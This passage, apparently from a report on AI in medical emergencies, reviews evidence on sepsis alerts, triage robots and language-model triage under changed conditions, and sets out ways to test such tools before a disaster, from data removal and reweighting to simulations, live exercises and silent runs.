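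A prediction tool is easier to test than a vaccine. A hospital can run it on last month's patient records in a few days, or let it make predictions that staff don't see and compare them with what happens. Either test could expose a model that only worked on the data its developers used, though neither would prove that the tool helps doctors make better decisions. An emergency lasting several months doesn't seem to justify skipping these tests.

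The train-crash calculation also suggests that officials should be slowest to relax human checks, because the staff's ability to catch errors mattered more there than the tool's accuracy. An authority that accepts less proof before an AI system is used has more reason to require those checks during use. The conditions on live facial recognition broadly follow this pattern, and emergency use authorisation does so to a lesser extent, through its reporting duties. A federal agency's waiver, however, can leave an AI system with neither the tests nor the oversight.

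## How well do AI systems and the people checking them perform when conditions change?

There is little evidence from real emergencies. In the clearest example, daily alerts from a sepsis warning tool rose 43% as COVID-19 reached American hospitals, but the researchers did not check how many alerts were right. Most other results come from past records, simulated disasters or routine care, and they suggest that AI systems often do worse in unfamiliar conditions. But people are not very accurate either. In a large hospital exercise, doctors put about a quarter of the casualties in the wrong category.

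### Sepsis alerts as COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, estimates each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used the same threshold for every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

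| Daily figures for all 24 hospitals | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | 35% fewer |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 | 43% more |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Two weeks later, the hospitals were getting 1,504 alerts a day, and 23% of patients had an alert. That share rose in most of the larger hospitals, while the smaller ones varied more.

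Hospitals had postponed planned surgery, which explains part of the change because the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have left the number of alerts at 953 a day and raised the share of patients with an alert only to 14%. The other 410 alerts a day need a different explanation, such as the COVID-19 patients themselves.

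Those extra alerts may have been correct. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, so there were more deteriorating patients for the tool to detect. However, staff need time to check even correct alerts. If each check took five minutes, the total would have risen from about 79 to 114 hours a day across the 24 hospitals, at a time when the pandemic was straining their staff. Wong and colleagues also point out that hospitals had designed their response to these alerts around bacterial infections, so it may not have suited patients with a virus.

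The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. The pause coincided with the rise in alerts, so the nurses seem to have noticed the problem quickly. But the rise took weeks, and after a train crash staff would have only a few hours to notice a problem.

Epic released a new version of the model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used earlier, it scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version is clearly better, but the study covered routine care and did not examine how the model performs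 in a surge.

The results also varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. Because hospitals can need different thresholds even in calm conditions, a single threshold is unlikely to suit both an ordinary day and a disaster.

### Could a hospital detect the change in time?

Many medical models are less accurate when used in new settings. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which were less accurate on data from outside the institution where they were developed. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 on an accuracy scale that runs from 0.5 to 1. The outside data reflected different scanners and patients rather than an emergency, but an emergency can also change who the patients are and how staff examine them.

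Subasri and colleagues tested whether hospitals could detect such distribution shifts and correct for them. They used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to build a model that predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained the model on records up to 2018, then ran it on records from 2019 and the first eight months of 2020 as if the hospitals had been using it at the time.

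The monitoring system compared the model's recent predictions with those for earlier patients. If the two sets differed by more than chance would explain, the patients or their data had probably changed. This check did not rely on patient outcomes, because a hospital that waited for deaths to reveal a faulty model would find out too late.

The system found no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic as a single period, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A long period can therefore hide a short disruption. Subasri and colleagues used a 14-day window for continuous monitoring, but even in that window, the patients from one night's train crash might be too few to notice.

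Changes in hospital routine mattered as well as changes in the patients. After one hospital changed how often it ordered a blood test used to detect heart failure, the model's score for patients with nervous-system diseases fell by 0.26. But when two other hospitals upgraded their test for heart damage, the system detected no shift. Doctors may skip some of their usual tests on the crash day, and these results suggest it would be hard to guess which tests the model could do without.

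The researchers also tried retraining the model whenever the system detected a shift. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged during the pandemic. They report an average gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model, but the size of the gain is less convincing than the finding that retraining helped, because it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The maximum score is 1, so the unchanged model would need to have scored 0.56 or less, but the paper's scores for different groups of diseases range from 0.75 to 0.87.

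Retraining could help in a pandemic but not in a train crash. The best results came from checking batches of 1,000 patient stays for a shift in the data and retraining on the previous 60 days of data. The emergency after a crash would end long before a hospital had collected that much data from it. Retraining can also erase what a model learned from ordinary patients, and Subasri and colleagues note that regulators have not made clear which parts of an authorised system may change.

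A monitoring system can also miss a change in the mix of patients. If a model works well for most patients but badly for one group, its overall accuracy falls when that group becomes more common. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, a 2024 simulation study, explains that this shift is hard to detect because hospitals often do not record the characteristic that defines the group.

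### Robots at simulated disasters

The most realistic tests of AI in mass-casualty incidents come from the Triage Challenge run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Teams sent robots and drones into staged disasters in 2024, 2025 and 2026 to find casualties and assess their injuries without touching them. The casualties were actors and medical mannequins.

*Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales et al., 2025) describes how one team, Chiron, did in the first round. Its robot carried cameras, radar and a microphone, and separate programs checked for signs such as severe bleeding, laboured breathing or closed eyes. In the field, many of these programs failed to return a result.

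The team filled the gaps with a Bayesian network, which links medical conditions by the probability that one accompanies another. The researchers based these probabilities on interviews with three emergency medicine experts because they had no suitable records of mass-casualty incidents. For example, the experts said that losing a leg almost always causes severe bleeding, and the researchers gave links that strong a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. If a camera detected the missing leg but not the bleeding, the network could infer the bleeding.

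The robot had to report nine signs for each of 20 casualties across two scenarios, a battlefield and an attack on a convoy. Without the network, it gave 55 of the 180 possible answers, and 25 were correct (14% of the total). With the network, it gave 171 answers, and 96 were correct (53%). Most of the improvement came from answering more often, but the correct share of the answers it gave also rose, from 45% to 56%. Some of those would have been right by luck, since a sign such as severe bleeding is either present or absent.

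The 53% also leaves out a third scenario, a plane crash, because a hardware failure kept the team from collecting usable data. If that scenario had also had ten casualties and every missing answer had counted as wrong, the overall figure would have been 36%. A hospital or ambulance service would want both figures, since a robot can't help casualties if its hardware fails. Despite the failure, Chiron came fourth out of 11 teams.

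The 2025 round shows how much the results can depend on the setting. It had two runs, which University of Maryland's *UMD’s Team RoboScout Delivers Again* describes as a daytime air crash and a night-time assault on a convoy. DARPA gave points for each injury a team identified correctly and deducted points for wrong reports. These are the scores of the seven teams with points in both runs:

| Team | Air crash by day | Convoy at night | Total |
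|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 176 | 181 | 357 |
| AIR TAGS | 33 | 110 | 143 |

DART won overall, but at night it scored 64% lower than by day, and three teams beat it. UAS-DTU came sixth by day and missed first place at night by one point. A buyer who had seen only the daytime run would have picked the wrong system for the night. The runs differed in more than the light, however, so the table doesn't show that darkness caused the changes.

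One explanation is that the robots recognise only what their developers trained them to recognise. In the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage*, a member of the RoboScout team says that people are good at spotting unusual casualties, such as someone half-buried in rubble or missing a limb, but that a robot will miss them if its training data included nothing similar.

RoboScout won the final of the DARPA Triage Challenge in November 2026, according to Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*. In the scenario, a tornado had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties, some trapped in basements and collapsed buildings. The team used its own drones and three robot dogs, and won $1.5 million.

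The final also tested whether the machines helped human medics. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* explains that teams first had to find and assess casualties without human help, and those that passed then worked alongside medics. Half of the combined score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and sorted casualties, and a fifth on how many severely injured people the medics treated before they "died". This is closer to real use than the earlier rounds, but DARPA's scoring rules do not mention a comparison with medics working alone, so a high score would show that the team did well without showing whether the machines had helped.

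### How accurate are people in the same conditions?

Von der Forst, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) report the best recent figures for hospital staff in *Improving preparedness for mass casualty incidents in hospitals*, which evaluates an exercise at Heidelberg University Hospital. The scenario was a boiler explosion in a public building. Professional actors with realistic make-up played 91 casualties, some of whom got worse if staff did not treat them in time. The staff knew the date but had no extra training beforehand.

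A surgeon and an anaesthetist assessed each arrival together, following the hospital's written triage procedure. Red meant an immediate threat to life, yellow meant serious but less urgent injuries, and green meant minor ones. Of the 69 casualties whom the researchers could track, the doctors put 75.4% in the correct category. They rated 15 (21.7%) as less urgent than they were and two as more urgent.

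Eight of those 15 were red casualties whom the doctors rated as yellow, including four with serious burns and two with amputations and severe blood loss. The hospital had planned for 30% of the casualties to be red. If the tracked group had the same mix, the doctors missed nearly four in ten of the people who most needed immediate treatment. Accuracy for the patients at greatest risk can therefore be much lower than the overall 75%.

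The other seven were yellow casualties rated as green, and nearly all of them had deafness and bleeding from the ears after the blast. A team of doctors made the same kind of mistake repeatedly, as software is often thought to do. It may be easy to correct, since the hospital now knows what to add to its training.

*Management of mass casualty incidents* (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies for a German medical guideline, and some of them show how human accuracy changes with time and setting. Dittmar and colleagues found that ambulance staff classified 84% of cases correctly after training but 77% at least a year later, though only 22 of the 76 people returned for the second test. People, like software, can also do better on a written test than in the field. Risavi and colleagues gave paramedics and emergency medical technicians the same kind of task on paper and with actors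 in make-up. They recognised about nine in ten red casualties either way, but their accuracy on yellow casualties fell from 57.7% on paper to 44.7% with actors.

Chiron's 53% and the Heidelberg doctors' 75.4% measure different things. The robot had to report nine separate signs from a distance, while the doctors could examine each patient and had to choose one of three categories. A robot could get several signs wrong and still choose the right category, or get eight signs right and miss the bleeding that would kill the patient. A fair comparison would require the robot and the doctors to sort the same casualties.

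### Language models in emergency departments

Two large studies from 2026 tested general-purpose language models on records of ordinary emergency visits. Both compared the models' ratings with those of staff on the Emergency Severity Index, which sorts patients into five levels. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the details of 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Agreement with the doctors ranged from 0.18 for the fast version of GPT-5 to 0.47 for DeepSeek. All the models tended to overtriage (rate patients as more urgent than they were), but with some dangerous exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the seven at choosing the right department but did poorly at recognising patients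 for the shock room, which takes the most critical cases. The fast version of GPT-5 identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors had decided to admit.

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' triage decisions with those of nurses for 16,107 visits by adults who walked into a German emergency department. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only one approach got above moderate agreement, by leading the model through the triage rules step by step. The wording of the instructions seemed to matter more than the choice of model. Most models were also too sure of their answers, and answers varied substantially in 23% of the cases the researchers repeated.

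The models in the Greek study date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But even perfect agreement in these studies would not show that a model could handle a mass-casualty incident. The Emergency Severity Index depends partly on how many tests and treatments a patient is likely to need, and it assumes the hospital can provide them. After a train crash, staff have to decide who gets the few available. The German patients had also walked in by themselves, which the worst-injured passengers could not do.

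The models in both studies also worked from information that staff had recorded under routine conditions, which in the Greek hospital included vital signs for most patients. During a surge, this information may be late, incomplete or missing. The models were scored on how well they matched the staff's ratings rather than on how well they predicted what happened to the patients, so a model could score well by making the same mistakes as the staff.

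In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 simulated cases from the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. The researchers adapted the cases from American hospital records to include the heat, crowding and long walks of the pilgrimage. Adding a conversation between nurse and patient to the medical data cut undertriage by 79.7%, and the model recognised 94.5% of the most urgent cases.

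That result is weak evidence of triage skill because another language model wrote the conversations already knowing the correct triage level. It had instructions to make the most urgent patients barely responsive and the least urgent ones mainly in need of reassurance, so GPT-5.2 could work out the level partly from how the patient behaved. Behavior is a less reliable guide with real patients, since a quiet one may be calm or dying. The researchers also tested one case at a time, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when hundreds of patients arrive at once.

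### Do people catch the errors?

The usual safeguard against a bad prediction is a person who can overrule it. There is little evidence on how well this works under pressure, and most of it concerns sepsis alerts in routine care.

According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major American health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If they had picked those alerts at random, they would have missed 87% of the correct ones. The figure does not show whether they chose better than that. The article blames alert fatigue and workload as much as the model.

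Ignoring most of the alerts may have been reasonable. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits in 2023 to two public emergency departments that still used the old version of the model. Within a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, so staff typically got no advance warning.

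The new version still produces many false alarms. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, or about three to seven false alarms for each correct one. The model keeps updating each patient's score, but most studies count only the highest one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the burden looks heavier for ward staff when every prediction is counted. Across 31,951 hospital stays, counting this way lowered the share of alerts that were correct from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

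Another problem arises if the tool depends on the people who are supposed to check it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* also reports that the old model's performance fell from 87% to 53% when the evaluation used only data from before staff ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model had partly learned to detect that a doctor already suspected sepsis. In a surge, busy doctors may order such tests later or not at all, and the model would then lack its most useful signal when they most needed a warning.

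A second opinion doesn't always help either. In the Heidelberg exercise, two emergency nurses quickly assessed each casualty before the doctors did so more carefully. The nurses got 76.8% right, one casualty more than the doctors. Von der Forst and colleagues do not report whether the two groups misjudged the same people, but the nurses' rating decided which entrance a casualty went to, so it may have influenced the doctors. A second doctor who must confirm the bed tool's ranking could be influenced in the same way if they see the ranking first.

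Busy staff might ignore a tool or follow it too readily, probably depending on which takes less effort. Staff can ignore a sepsis alert by doing nothing, but if a tool has already ranked patients, the easiest course is to accept the ranking. High rates of ignored alerts are therefore weak evidence that a hospital's doctors won't trust a ranking too much.

The evidence that urgency makes people trust automated advice more comes largely from outside medicine. The 2004 paper that the FDA cites on this point came from an aerospace conference. Human checks can also fail when too many requests arrive at once, as happened in the Waymo power cut. Neither the paper nor the power cut shows how a tired doctor responds to a wrong prediction about a patient.

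The train-crash calculation used invented figures for the share of errors that staff miss, and none of the hospital studies above measured that share. Researchers could measure it by giving clinicians the same set of recommendations, some deliberately wrong, and varying the time available and the number of patients waiting. The sepsis studies did not control these conditions, so they cannot separate the effect of overwork from the effect of a tool that is often wrong.

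### Can AI help when staff are overloaded?

Overload could also make a tool more useful, because people working without it also perform worse when overloaded. The closest evidence comes from three crowded emergency departments in one American health system, which introduced software that recommends a triage level for each patient and explains why. Nurses could still disagree with it. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) compared 170,723 visits in the 180 days before and after the change at each site.

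The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, a drop of 19 minutes, or about 16 after the researchers adjusted for other differences. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits without more staff or space. One reason was that nurses placed more patients in the two least urgent levels (35.4%, up from 23.9%), so more people could go through a fast track instead of waiting for a bed.

The same change could be dangerous after a train crash if some of those patients were less stable than they looked. The study is also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between 2021 and 2023, when the sites adopted the software, may have affected the results. Levin works for Danaher, a company that sells diagnostic equipment.

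Experience with another sepsis tool, TREWS, suggests that staff will respond to alerts that fit their work. Developers at Johns Hopkins University designed it with nurses and intensive-care doctors. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that a study at several hospitals found fewer deaths from sepsis and faster antibiotic treatment. TREWS also differed from the Epic model in its data and institutional support, so the staff's involvement may not be the only reason for these results.

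Neither result shows that AI helps most when staff are busiest. Levin and colleagues studied departments that were crowded both before and after they adopted the software, and did not compare quiet shifts with busy ones. A hospital that already uses such a tool could check its own records to see whether nurses' decisions improved more on nights when the waiting room was full.

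## How can a developer test a system for an emergency that has not happened?

A developer cannot arrange a train crash, and usable records of past disasters are scarce. It can, however, reproduce parts of an emergency, such as missing data, sicker patients or a shortage of beds, and then see how they combine in an exercise. A sensible order runs from the cheapest tests to the most realistic ones:

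1. List the conditions that could change.
2. Remove or corrupt the tool's inputs.
3. Reweight past records to resemble the patients of a disaster.
4. Simulate queues and scarce beds.
5. Use the tool in live exercises.
6. Run the tool silently during real surges.
7. Monitor for conditions outside those tested.

The first four steps need past records, a computer and some of the clinicians' time, while the last three need a hospital willing to take part. Even all seven steps together can't prove that a tool is safe in a disaster, but if a tool fails a test in the first four, the developer doesn't need to go on to the last three.

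### Why are records of disasters so scarce?

The most direct test would be to run a tool on records from past mass-casualty incidents. The NIGHTINGALE project, an EU-funded effort to build tools for first responders, found few such records. Caviglia explains in *Bridging Data Gaps in Emergency Care* that responders at these incidents are too busy saving lives to write down much about patients' vital signs or treatment. Mobile intensive-care units may monitor patients continuously, but crews typically don't store the readings because they don't need them for immediate treatment decisions. The project also found it hard to use the data that did exist in compliance with EU privacy law.

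The project's engineers had to use hospital records instead. These do not cover casualties' condition before they reach hospital, or how they progress after treatment at the scene. The records can also mislead if they leave out treatment. For example, a patient whose blood oxygen is normal only because of an oxygen mask may look as healthy as one breathing unaided.

The triage methods that people use have a similar weakness. Cuthbertson, Weinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden-Onset Disaster Mass-Casualty Incident Response*, a study of expert opinion for the same project, note that researchers have validated these methods mainly on everyday trauma patients. Disasters are too unpredictable for conventional trials. A hospital that rejected an AI tool for lack of disaster data would therefore fall back on a method that may have little disaster data either.

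Caviglia recommends transfer learning, in which developers adapt a large model trained on other data, using a smaller set of relevant records. This could reduce the number of disaster records needed to build a tool, but the developer would still need separate records to test it. Caviglia also suggests wearable sensors and speech-to-text software that would collect data without distracting responders. Because mass-casualty incidents are rare, gathering enough good data this way may take a long time.

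### What happens when data are missing or wrong?

The developer can start by listing what an emergency could change. For the bed-planning tool, the list would include the patients' injuries, how quickly they arrive, which test results are late, who is on duty and how many beds are free. It should also include the decision that the predictions inform. A change in that decision is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the tool's data.

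Nurses, laboratory staff and ambulance crews will think of conditions that the developer would miss, but their list will still omit any that nobody imagined. Ten conditions that can each be normal or abnormal produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many to test in an exercise. A developer could instead test each abnormal condition alone, then the 45 pairs, then a few larger combinations that a plausible disaster would cause.

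The second step is to remove from ordinary records the information that would be missing in a disaster and see how much worse the predictions become. Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) tried a version of this in *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, using emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a widely used database of hospital records. Their models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital or unexpectedly need intensive care within 24 hours.

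One version of the models used full hospital data from the first hour, including five blood measurements. Another used only what responders might have in the field, such as vital signs, simple observations and the patient's complaint. In a second analysis, the researchers started with vital signs and observations and then added the blood tests. These are the scores on the usual scale, where 0.5 is guesswork:

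| Model | Full hospital data | Field data | Vital signs and observations | The same plus blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| XGBoost | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LightGBM | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The best score was 0.73 with full hospital data and 0.79 with field data, so the models appeared to do better with less information. Sebastian and colleagues suspect the early blood results were noisy. But in their second analysis, adding blood tests raised the random forest's score from 0.76 to 0.82.

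The small sample may explain much of this. The researchers used a demonstration version of the database, with 222 visits by 64 patients, and kept 30% of it for testing, or about 67 visits, of which roughly 18 would have ended in intensive care. With so few cases, a score of 0.79 has a margin of error of at least 0.13, which is twice the gap between the two best scores. LightGBM also did worse than chance with full hospital data but scored 0.79 in the second analysis with most of the same inputs. The benchmark is therefore more useful as a method than as evidence that field data are good enough. Sebastian and colleagues plan to repeat it on the full database.

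A larger sample would still show only how well the models perform without blood tests, because the patients were ordinary ones whose vital signs hospital staff had measured. The field data also included the urgency level that staff had assigned at triage. This was among the strongest predictors, so the models relied partly on the judgment of someone who had already assessed the patient. A developer could remove the urgency level too and measure how much the score fell.

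How a tool fills in missing values also matters. Sebastian and colleagues replaced them with the average, which is common practice. But on the night of the crash, the sickest patients may go straight to surgery before anyone records their blood pressure. The tool would then assign them the average and might rate them as healthier than they are. Deleting values at random would not reveal this problem, so the developer should delete them in the pattern that a disaster would produce.

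The developer should also test the tool with wrong data. *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform* (Alnuaimi, 2025) describes a planned military system that would reject impossible readings, such as a blood-oxygen level of 500%, and ask for a new measurement. That check would not catch a plausible reading from the wrong patient. A developer can test for this by swapping two patients' readings and seeing whether the tool flags the error or its users notice it.

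Tools built on language models need another check first, because they can give different answers to the same question. Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, ran two such triage tools 20 times on each of 40 cases. One gave each case the same urgency level every time, while the other gave its most common answer in 85% of runs on average. A developer who hasn't measured this variation beforehand could mistake it for an effect of the missing data. In a separate test on 10,030 cases, however, the more consistent tool was less accurate, giving the right level 43% of the time compared with 57% for the other.

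### Making ordinary patients resemble a disaster

Reweighting counts some past records more than others so that the weighted records match the mix of patients expected in a disaster. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 routine records, 1% of them for severe cases, and plans for a disaster in which half the patients are severe cases. Each of the 100 severe records would count as 50 records, and each of the 9,900 others as about half a record (0.505).

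Suppose also that the tool misjudges 30% of severe patients and 5% of the others. Its error rate on the routine records is 5.25%, because severe patients hardly affect the average. Reweighting raises the error rate to 17.5%, which is a better estimate for a night when half the patients are severely ill.

The new figure is much less certain than the old one. A standard formula shows how much information the reweighted records contain:

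Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

The weights add up to 10,000, and the square of that total is 100,000,000. The squares of the individual weights add up to about 252,525, nearly all of it from the severe cases. Dividing 100,000,000 by 252,525 gives 396, so the 10,000 records carry about as much information as 396 records of patients in the disaster mix. The 17.5% has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, whereas 10,000 records in the right mix would have given a margin of less than 1 point.

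The number of severe records limits the effective sample size. If the hospital added a million mild cases, the effective sample size would rise only to 400. Another 100 severe cases would nearly double it, to 784. A developer preparing for disasters should therefore look for more severe cases, for example at trauma centres, instead of simply collecting more data.

The results from Heerschap and colleagues show why the patient mix matters. Their more accurate tool undertriaged 13.1% of all patients, but 67.1% of those at the most urgent of the five levels. If half the patients had been at that level, the tool would have undertriaged at least a third of all patients, even if it undertriaged none of the others. The size of the errors also matters. When this tool was wrong, it was almost always by one level, whereas the other tool put 45.1% of the most urgent patients at least two levels too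 low.

Reweighting can only use patients who are already in the records, so it cannot test the tool on blast injuries if the hospital has never treated one. The severe cases in routine records may also be mostly older people with infections, while the crash brings in younger people with crushed limbs. The developer cannot learn how the tool would handle a crush injury by counting an infection 50 times.

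### Why scarcity can change the right answer

Reweighting changes how many patients there are of each kind, but assumes that outcomes within each kind stay the same. A shortage breaks that assumption because it changes the treatment patients receive.

Suppose 10% of severe patients die if they get an intensive-care bed and 40% die if they don't. On ordinary days they all get one, so the records show a death rate of 10%, and counting each record a thousand times would not change that rate. If only half get a bed on the night of the crash, 25% will die.

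Length of stay changes for the same reason. In a quiet week, a doctor might keep a patient in intensive care for a fifth day as a precaution because nobody else needs the bed. During a shortage, the same patient might move to an ordinary ward after three days. A tool trained on data from quiet weeks would predict five days and be wrong, even though nothing about the patient had changed.

The hospital may have a few records from earlier shortages, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, but those patients had a different illness. Beyond those records, the developer has to rely on clinicians' estimates of what would happen to patients without a bed. It should then repeat the test with lower and higher estimates, because a tool that looks good under only one estimate is a poor choice for a crisis.

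Even with perfect predictions, the right decision might differ because a mass-casualty incident changes the aim from doing the best for each patient to saving the most lives. Suppose two patients need the last bed:

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the bed | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 60% | 80% |
| Days needed | 10 | 2 |

If the doctor considers only these two, the first patient has the stronger claim, because the bed raises their chance of survival by 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for the second. But over ten days, five patients like the second could use the bed in turn, which would save 1.5 lives on average, compared with 0.4 if the first patient had it. The ten-day comparison holds only if such patients keep arriving or can safely wait. If everyone needs a bed in the same hour, a short stay helps only those who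 come later.

A developer that scored the tool against doctors' routine decisions would count the choice that saves the most lives as an error. According to Cuthbertson and colleagues, a casualty's triage category in a mass-casualty incident changes with the number of patients and the resources that have arrived. The correct answers for a test therefore have to state how many beds and staff are available. Clinicians and ethicists should write these answers before the test, because choosing between the two aims is a moral decision that accuracy figures cannot settle.

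### Simulating queues and scarce beds

A developer can simulate a limited number of beds and see which patients would get one based on the tool's predictions. Garber and Okhrin did this for ordinary bed planning with the simulated intensive-care unit described in the first section. For the crash, a developer could vary the number of free beds, the accuracy of the predictions and the death rate of patients who don't get a bed. The developer could also compare the tool with a simple rule, such as giving each bed to the first patient who needs it. If the tool does no better than that rule, the hospital has little reason to rely on it to choose between patients.

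Simulations also show whether human checks can keep up, if they model when decisions arrive and not just the daily total. In the earlier example, a second doctor needed five minutes to confirm each of the 120 decisions on the day of the crash. That doctor can confirm 12 an hour, more than the daily average of 5 an hour. But if 60 of the decisions arrive within two hours, 36 will still be waiting at the end of that time, and the last will wait another three hours. Adding another checker would cut that wait to half an hour, and adding two would prevent the backlog.

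A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. One built on the assumption that doctors always follow the tool cannot show what happens when they ignore it. Simulations are therefore more useful for finding bottlenecks and comparing plans than for predicting how many people will die.

A European Commission regulation already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to run surge tests on their systems every year. One test uses twice the highest number of messages, such as new orders and cancellations, that the firm sent and received in the previous six months. Another uses twice the firm's highest trading volume. The tests must not affect live trading.

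The tests must also cover the firm's safeguards, including the "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and must plan for the loss of staff, data or suppliers. A hospital could likewise practise allocating beds after switching the tool off.

The doubling rule for message volume is simple, and a regulator can check whether a firm followed it. But ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, acknowledges that testing the full trading cycle, from creating an order to processing the completed trade, is more complex. It therefore asks for a "reasonable level of assurance" that systems can cope.

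The rule would not work unchanged in hospitals, for two reasons. First, recent peaks are a poor guide to demand in a disaster. If the bed tool's busiest day in the past six months involved 55 decisions, doubling that would give 110, fewer than the 120 on the day of the crash. A hospital should base the test on its disaster plan instead. Second, volume tests measure only whether a system keeps working, so the bed tool could pass by returning every prediction on time even if half of them were wrong.

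### What can a live exercise show?

A developer can run an exercise in which staff use the tool amid the confusion of a simulated emergency. Violante notes in an article on the DARPA challenge that researchers cannot study a real disaster as they would a laboratory experiment. The challenge's organisers staged one instead, with some casualties slumped in cars and others walking around asking for help. This realism matters because a tool may depend on steps that staff skip under pressure, such as scanning a wristband or entering a patient's age.

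The most informative exercise would compare teams that have the tool with teams that don't. Alnuaimi proposes this for the planned military system. After laboratory tests, researchers would randomly assign units in field drills to ordinary triage or to the software's guidance. They would measure how long triage took, how hard the medics found it and how often the software agreed with qualified medics, aiming for at least 85% agreement. Nobody has yet tested the system in the field.

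Agreement with medics is a weak measure of success, because the medics can be wrong. In an exercise, the organisers decide what is wrong with each casualty, so they can score both the tool and the medics against the correct answers. They can also include deliberately wrong predictions to measure how many the staff catch.

The bed tool is especially hard to test in an exercise, because the actors go home the same evening and have no real length of stay. The organisers could base each actor's records on a former trauma patient whose stay is known, but that stay would date from a time when beds were available. An exercise is therefore a better test of whether predictions reach the right doctor in time, and of what the doctor does with them, than of whether they are accurate.

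Exercises also involve too few cases to rule out rare failures. Suppose a hospital runs an exercise with 60 casualties and the tool does not fail once. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. This result therefore rules out failure rates above about 5% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate of 3% or 4%.

There is a shortcut for this calculation. If a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible:

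| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In the large Heidelberg exercise, researchers could track 69 casualties. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, or five exercises of that size. If one case fails, the hospital needs about 470 in total to support the same claim.

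The arithmetic also assumes that failures happen independently. Some failures affect every patient at once, such as the broken feed of laboratory results in the first section, which occurred in one crash out of five. For these, the number of exercises matters more than the number of simulated casualties. A single exercise would miss that fault 80% of the time, and the hospital would need 14 exercises for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It would be much cheaper to disconnect the feed on purpose and see what happens.

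### Running the tool silently

In a silent run, the tool makes predictions that staff do not see, and the developer later compares them with what happened. A hospital could do this during a bad influenza season, a heatwave or a multiple-vehicle accident without putting patients at risk from a wrong prediction.

A silent run shows which information was available at the time. Past records can mislead, because staff may complete them hours after the event. A blood result that appears in the record for 8 p.m. may have reached the ward at 11 p.m., after a doctor had to choose who got the bed. The developer should therefore save the tool's inputs each time it makes a prediction, and record when each result arrived.

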